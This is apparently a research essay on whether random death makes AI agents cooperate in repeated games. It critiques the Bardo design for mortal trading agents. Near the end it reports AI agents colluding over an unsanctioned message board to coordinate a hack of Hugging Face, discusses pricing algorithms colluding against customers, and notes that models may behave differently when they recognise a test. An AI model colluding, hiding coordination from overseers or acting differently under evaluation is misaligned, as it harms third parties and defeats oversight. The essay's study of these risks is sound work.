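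When each agent has a 63 per cent chance of surviving, both members of a pair survive about 40 per cent of the time, so partnerships last as long as in the group with δ = 0.4. The incentive to cooperate is also the same if there are no records. Records prevent a defector from escaping punishment by outliving a partner, so only the agent's own chance of survival matters, and 0.63 is above the threshold of 0.5.

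The table shows what we should see under five explanations of why agents cooperate.

| Explanation | Exactly 10 rounds | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.4 | Deaths, no records | Deaths, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents weigh the future they could lose | Defect | Cooperate | Mostly defect | Mostly defect | Cooperate |
| Not knowing the end is enough | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
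| The risk of ending creates urgency | More cooperation near the end | Some cooperation | More than at δ = 0.9 | More than at δ = 0.9 | More than at δ = 0.9 |
| Agents follow a familiar script | Defect near the end | Cooperate | Cooperate | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
| Agents cooperate regardless | Cooperate, even in round 10 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

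Some models may well fit the last row. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games and found that some cooperated most of the time even when nobody could punish a defection, while others defected from the first round on. People usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in a known last round.

The first row also needs careful reading, because agents who weigh the future may still defect at δ = 0.9, where mutual defection is an equilibrium. The differences between groups are therefore better evidence than any single rate. At δ = 0.4 the agents could take turns cooperating, which would average out to 50 per cent cooperation. An agent that reasons imperfectly may cooperate for several rounds of a ten-round game, as people do.

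The main measures should be the first move and what agents do after a defection, because opening moves make up a larger share of short games, which would distort an average over all moves. Agents who meet affect one another, so researchers should also treat each pair as one observation. If partners change, each run of the whole population counts as one observation, even with a thousand agents.

These groups differ in whether the end is random or known. Testing whether mortals cooperate more than immortals requires two more groups, whose points lose 10 per cent of their value each round. The immortals' game has no end, while the mortals' game also has a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each round. The weight on the next round is 0.9 for the immortals and 0.81 for the mortals, so standard theory gives no reason to expect the mortals to cooperate more. If they did so anyway, under neutral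 wording and in several models, that would be evidence that random death affects cooperation in some way other than by shortening the future.

### A design for mortal trading agents

Bardo's *Stochastic Mortality* is part of a draft specification for AI agents that trade in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain do the work of banks and exchanges. It probably dates from early 2026, since its companion, Bardo's *Five-Layer Architecture* (2026), is dated 17 March. An agent can die by running out of money, by making predictions that no longer fit the market, or at random. The risk of random death recurs every "tick" of about 40 seconds, or roughly 2,160 times a day.

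Bardo's *The Mortality Thesis* calls random death "the Optimal Cooperation Mechanism" in a heading. It argues that random death is better than a known end, which destroys cooperation, and better than immortality, which lets agents put off sharing what they know forever. Theory supports the comparison with a known end well, although people cooperate more before a known end than theory predicts. Support for the comparison with no end is much weaker, because in the basic repeated game a risk of death only reduces the reason to cooperate.

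Two of the results the designers cite don't support their claims. The players in Kreps and colleagues' model know exactly how long the game is and are uncertain about each other, so the designers are wrong to cite it as showing that a little uncertainty about a game's length makes cooperation rational. A small chance of going past the expected last round also isn't enough to break backward induction, contrary to what the designers say. If each further round has only a 10 per cent chance of happening, a player with our payoffs still does better to defect.

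They also cite Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule that selection favours cooperation when b/c > k, and apply it to an agent that passes on knowledge as it dies. But that rule depends on neighbours competing to fill the empty place with their own offspring. In Bardo, the owner decides whether to replace a dead agent, and the replacement can inherit from the dead one. The rule also does not determine how often agents should die.

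### Agents with one owner

The cooperation that matters most in Bardo is between agents with the same owner. The designers assume that such agents are fully "related", so each counts a benefit to another as if it were its own, and that an agent loses almost nothing by sharing knowledge. Sharing is then trivially worthwhile, as they observe, but this holds at every death rate, including zero. With our payoffs, players who valued each other's points as their own would cooperate even in a single round, so there would be no dilemma for random death to solve.

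The designers see a possible conflict, because an agent might prefer to exploit a trading opportunity alone. They argue that a mortal agent has less reason to hoard what it knows, since it may die before it can use it. But the agent it shares with may die too. The designers' formulas multiply the value of hoarding by the first agent's chance of surviving and the value of sharing by the second agent's. If the two chances are equal, they cancel, and the first agent faces the same choice as an immortal one.

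An owner would still have a good reason to want sharing, because it keeps knowledge from being lost when a single agent dies. But the specification already provides for a snapshot of each agent's knowledge every six hours, which gives much of the same protection.

Bardo also makes agents share more as their risk of death rises. An agent shares an item if its confidence in the item is above a threshold, which falls in a straight line from 0.6 at no risk to 0.3 when the risk reaches 0.0005 per tick. A young, healthy agent has a risk of about one in a million per tick. Its threshold is therefore

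0.6 − 0.3 × (0.000001/0.0005) = 0.5994.

The designers say random death should change behaviour from the first tick, but this rule would affect only items with confidence between 0.5994 and 0.6. In their table of sharing thresholds, they describe the pressure on healthy middle-aged agents as "negligible".

Older agents would share much more, but that wouldn't be evidence for the theory, because the designers wrote the response into the program. They could set the threshold to 0.3 for every agent and get the same sharing without any deaths.

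### Errors in the death rates

The specification gives a formula for the risk of random death. For an agent whose predictions are as good as possible, the risk at tick t is

0.000001 + 0.00000001 × e^(0.00005t),

up to a maximum of 0.001. The next table compares the designers' published figures with what the formula gives at 2,160 ticks a day. The survival figures count random death only.

| Age | Risk per million ticks, published | Risk per million ticks, formula | Survival, published | Survival, formula |
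|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 26 | 1.3 | 99.8% | 93% |
| 46 days | 149 | 2.4 | 97.5% | 88% |
| 60 days | 659 | 7.5 | 95.4% | 77% |
| 90 days | 1,000 | 168 | 82.1% | 3% |

The published risks and survival rates are both too high for the formula, and they can't both be right. If the risk were 26 in a million at 30 days and rising, at most 40 per cent of the agents alive at 30 days would reach 46 days, but the published survival rates imply that nearly 98 per cent would.

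The designers also give the daily risk of death at the maximum rate as about 8.6 per cent, but a risk of 0.001 on each of 2,160 ticks compounds to about 88 per cent a day. The difference could determine whether two old agents can cooperate. If they dealt with each other once a day, they would have an 84 per cent chance of meeting again by the designers' figure, but only about 1 per cent by the correct one.

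Mortality that rises with age might lead even young agents to defect. By the formula, two healthy agents of the same age that meet daily have less than a one in four chance of meeting again from about day 96 on. With our payoffs, they would defect at that age. If they reasoned backward from it, they would defect from the start, although only a few pairs in a million would live that long. Agents that dealt with each other on every tick would avoid this problem, because their chance of meeting again never falls below 99.8 per cent.

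### Deaths that agents can see coming

Bardo's random deaths aren't random to an agent that knows how the program generates them. On each tick, the program feeds the agent's permanent identity number and the tick number into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. If that number is lower than the current risk, the agent dies. An agent can therefore compute all its future rolls in advance, and the designers estimate that computing a million would take about ten milliseconds.

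They knew this when they chose the method. They reply that the agent can't change the result, that knowing the rolls is no more useful than knowing the risk, and that the agent can't foresee the risk exactly, because the risk depends on how well the agent will be predicting the market by then.

The first reply fails because players in a ten-round game can't change the last round either, and knowing about it is enough to unravel cooperation. The second confuses knowing the odds with knowing the outcome, like assuming that anyone who knows a die has six sides also knows how it will land.

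The third is partly right, but poor predictions can only raise the risk, and at most triple it. An agent can therefore find the first tick on which its roll would be fatal even with perfect predictions, and it can't live past that tick. For half of all agents, that tick comes within about 73 days. Random death is possible on only about two earlier ticks on average, and then only if the agent's predictions are poor enough. An agent might learn, for example, that it could die on tick 90,000 and will certainly be dead by tick 150,000.

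Anyone who knows the agent's identity number can do the same calculation. The designers count this as an advantage because owners can check that a death was genuine. But it also means that two trading partners can both know a limit on how long they will deal with each other, which a random end was supposed to prevent. Cooperation might still survive if records and successors outlast both agents, as it can in an organisation whose members know when they will retire, but that is not the reason the designers give.

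The problem looks fixable. The program could add a secret number to each roll, publish a hash of that number when it creates the agent, and reveal the number after the death, so owners could still check the result. Another document, Bardo's *Mortality Architecture*, already describes a fresh random draw on each tick. But its default risk of death is at least 100 times as high as a young agent's under the formula, which would give an average life of less than five days.

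### The designers' control group

To their credit, Bardo's designers call immortality "a testable hypothesis" and plan to use immortal agents as a control group, but the immortal setting turns off all three causes of death at once. If the mortal agents did better, the cause might be the need to earn money or the removal of agents whose predictions were out of date. The designers' main prediction, that immortal agents will perform worse as markets change, is also about learning rather than cooperation.

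Another setting is closer to a proper test because it switches off only random death. But owners choose whether to use it, and the system labels agents that have it on so that others may give their knowledge less weight. A fair trial would assign the setting at random, hide the label, and turn off the rule that makes agents share more as their risk rises.

The designers also have reasons for ending agents' lives that don't depend on the game theory. An agent's model may go out of date, and an attacker can plant false information in a long-lived agent's memory. These reasons could justify limited lifespans even if random death did nothing for cooperation, though retraining an agent or resetting its memory might also deal with either problem.

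### Cooperation against everyone else

Even if a model convincingly shows that cooperation rises, the rise might be harmful. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that we generally want firms to compete on price, so we may want to prevent their pricing algorithms from cooperating. With our payoffs, two firms together earn 6 points a round if both keep prices high and 2 if both undercut. If high prices take 5 points from their customers, the firms gain 4, but firms and customers together lose 1. A regulator would then prefer a δ too low to sustain cooperation.

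Agents can also cooperate to break rules. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face over several days.

An experiment should include someone outside the game whose payoff depends on what the players do. An arrangement that makes agents better at helping each other may also make them better at colluding, and a designer needs to know both effects before using it. Bardo's agents could face this problem if those with different owners began to share trading plans.

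### From games to real tasks

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more experiments with the prisoner's dilemma are unlikely to tell us whether advanced agents will be safe. Its author, Cecilia Elena Tilli, gives four reasons:

- The games are too simple to generalise from, while in more complex ones it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
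- Language models respond strongly to wording and have probably seen the famous games in training.
- A model that isn't good at pursuing goals may cooperate through incompetence, which could give false reassurance.
- Models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

The objection about incompetence is probably weaker now. In *CoopEval*, recent models nearly always defected in single-round games, and when they cooperated in the other arrangements, they usually gave self-interest as the reason. The other three objections still apply, and better models may be better at recognising a test.

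Tilli proposes measuring separate properties of agents. Several bear directly on mortality, such as how much an agent discounts later rewards, whether it expects its reputation to matter, and whether it responds consistently to the same incentives in different settings. Researchers can test each property with many different tasks, including some that won't look like tests, and then use a full simulation to check whether the properties predict what a group of agents does. Tilli admits that this approach depends on choosing the right properties. Also, the habits that today's models learn from training to be helpful may tell us little about agents trained for other purposes.

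A test for random death might use two coding agents that maintain different parts of a program, where each can spend time fixing faults that mainly affect the other. Their instructions would not mention a game or a table of payoffs, but the project plan would make it clear whether the partnership had a 90 or a 40 per cent chance of continuing each week. Researchers would first measure how each agent values later rewards and use that to predict when it would help. If agents that cooperated at δ = 0.9 and defected at δ = 0.4 in the laboratory game also helped at 90 per cent but not at 40, that would be some evidence that the game predicts how they behave at work. If they always helped, or stopped helping for reasons unrelated to the project's future, the laboratory result would be a poor guide to how long designers should let such agents run.
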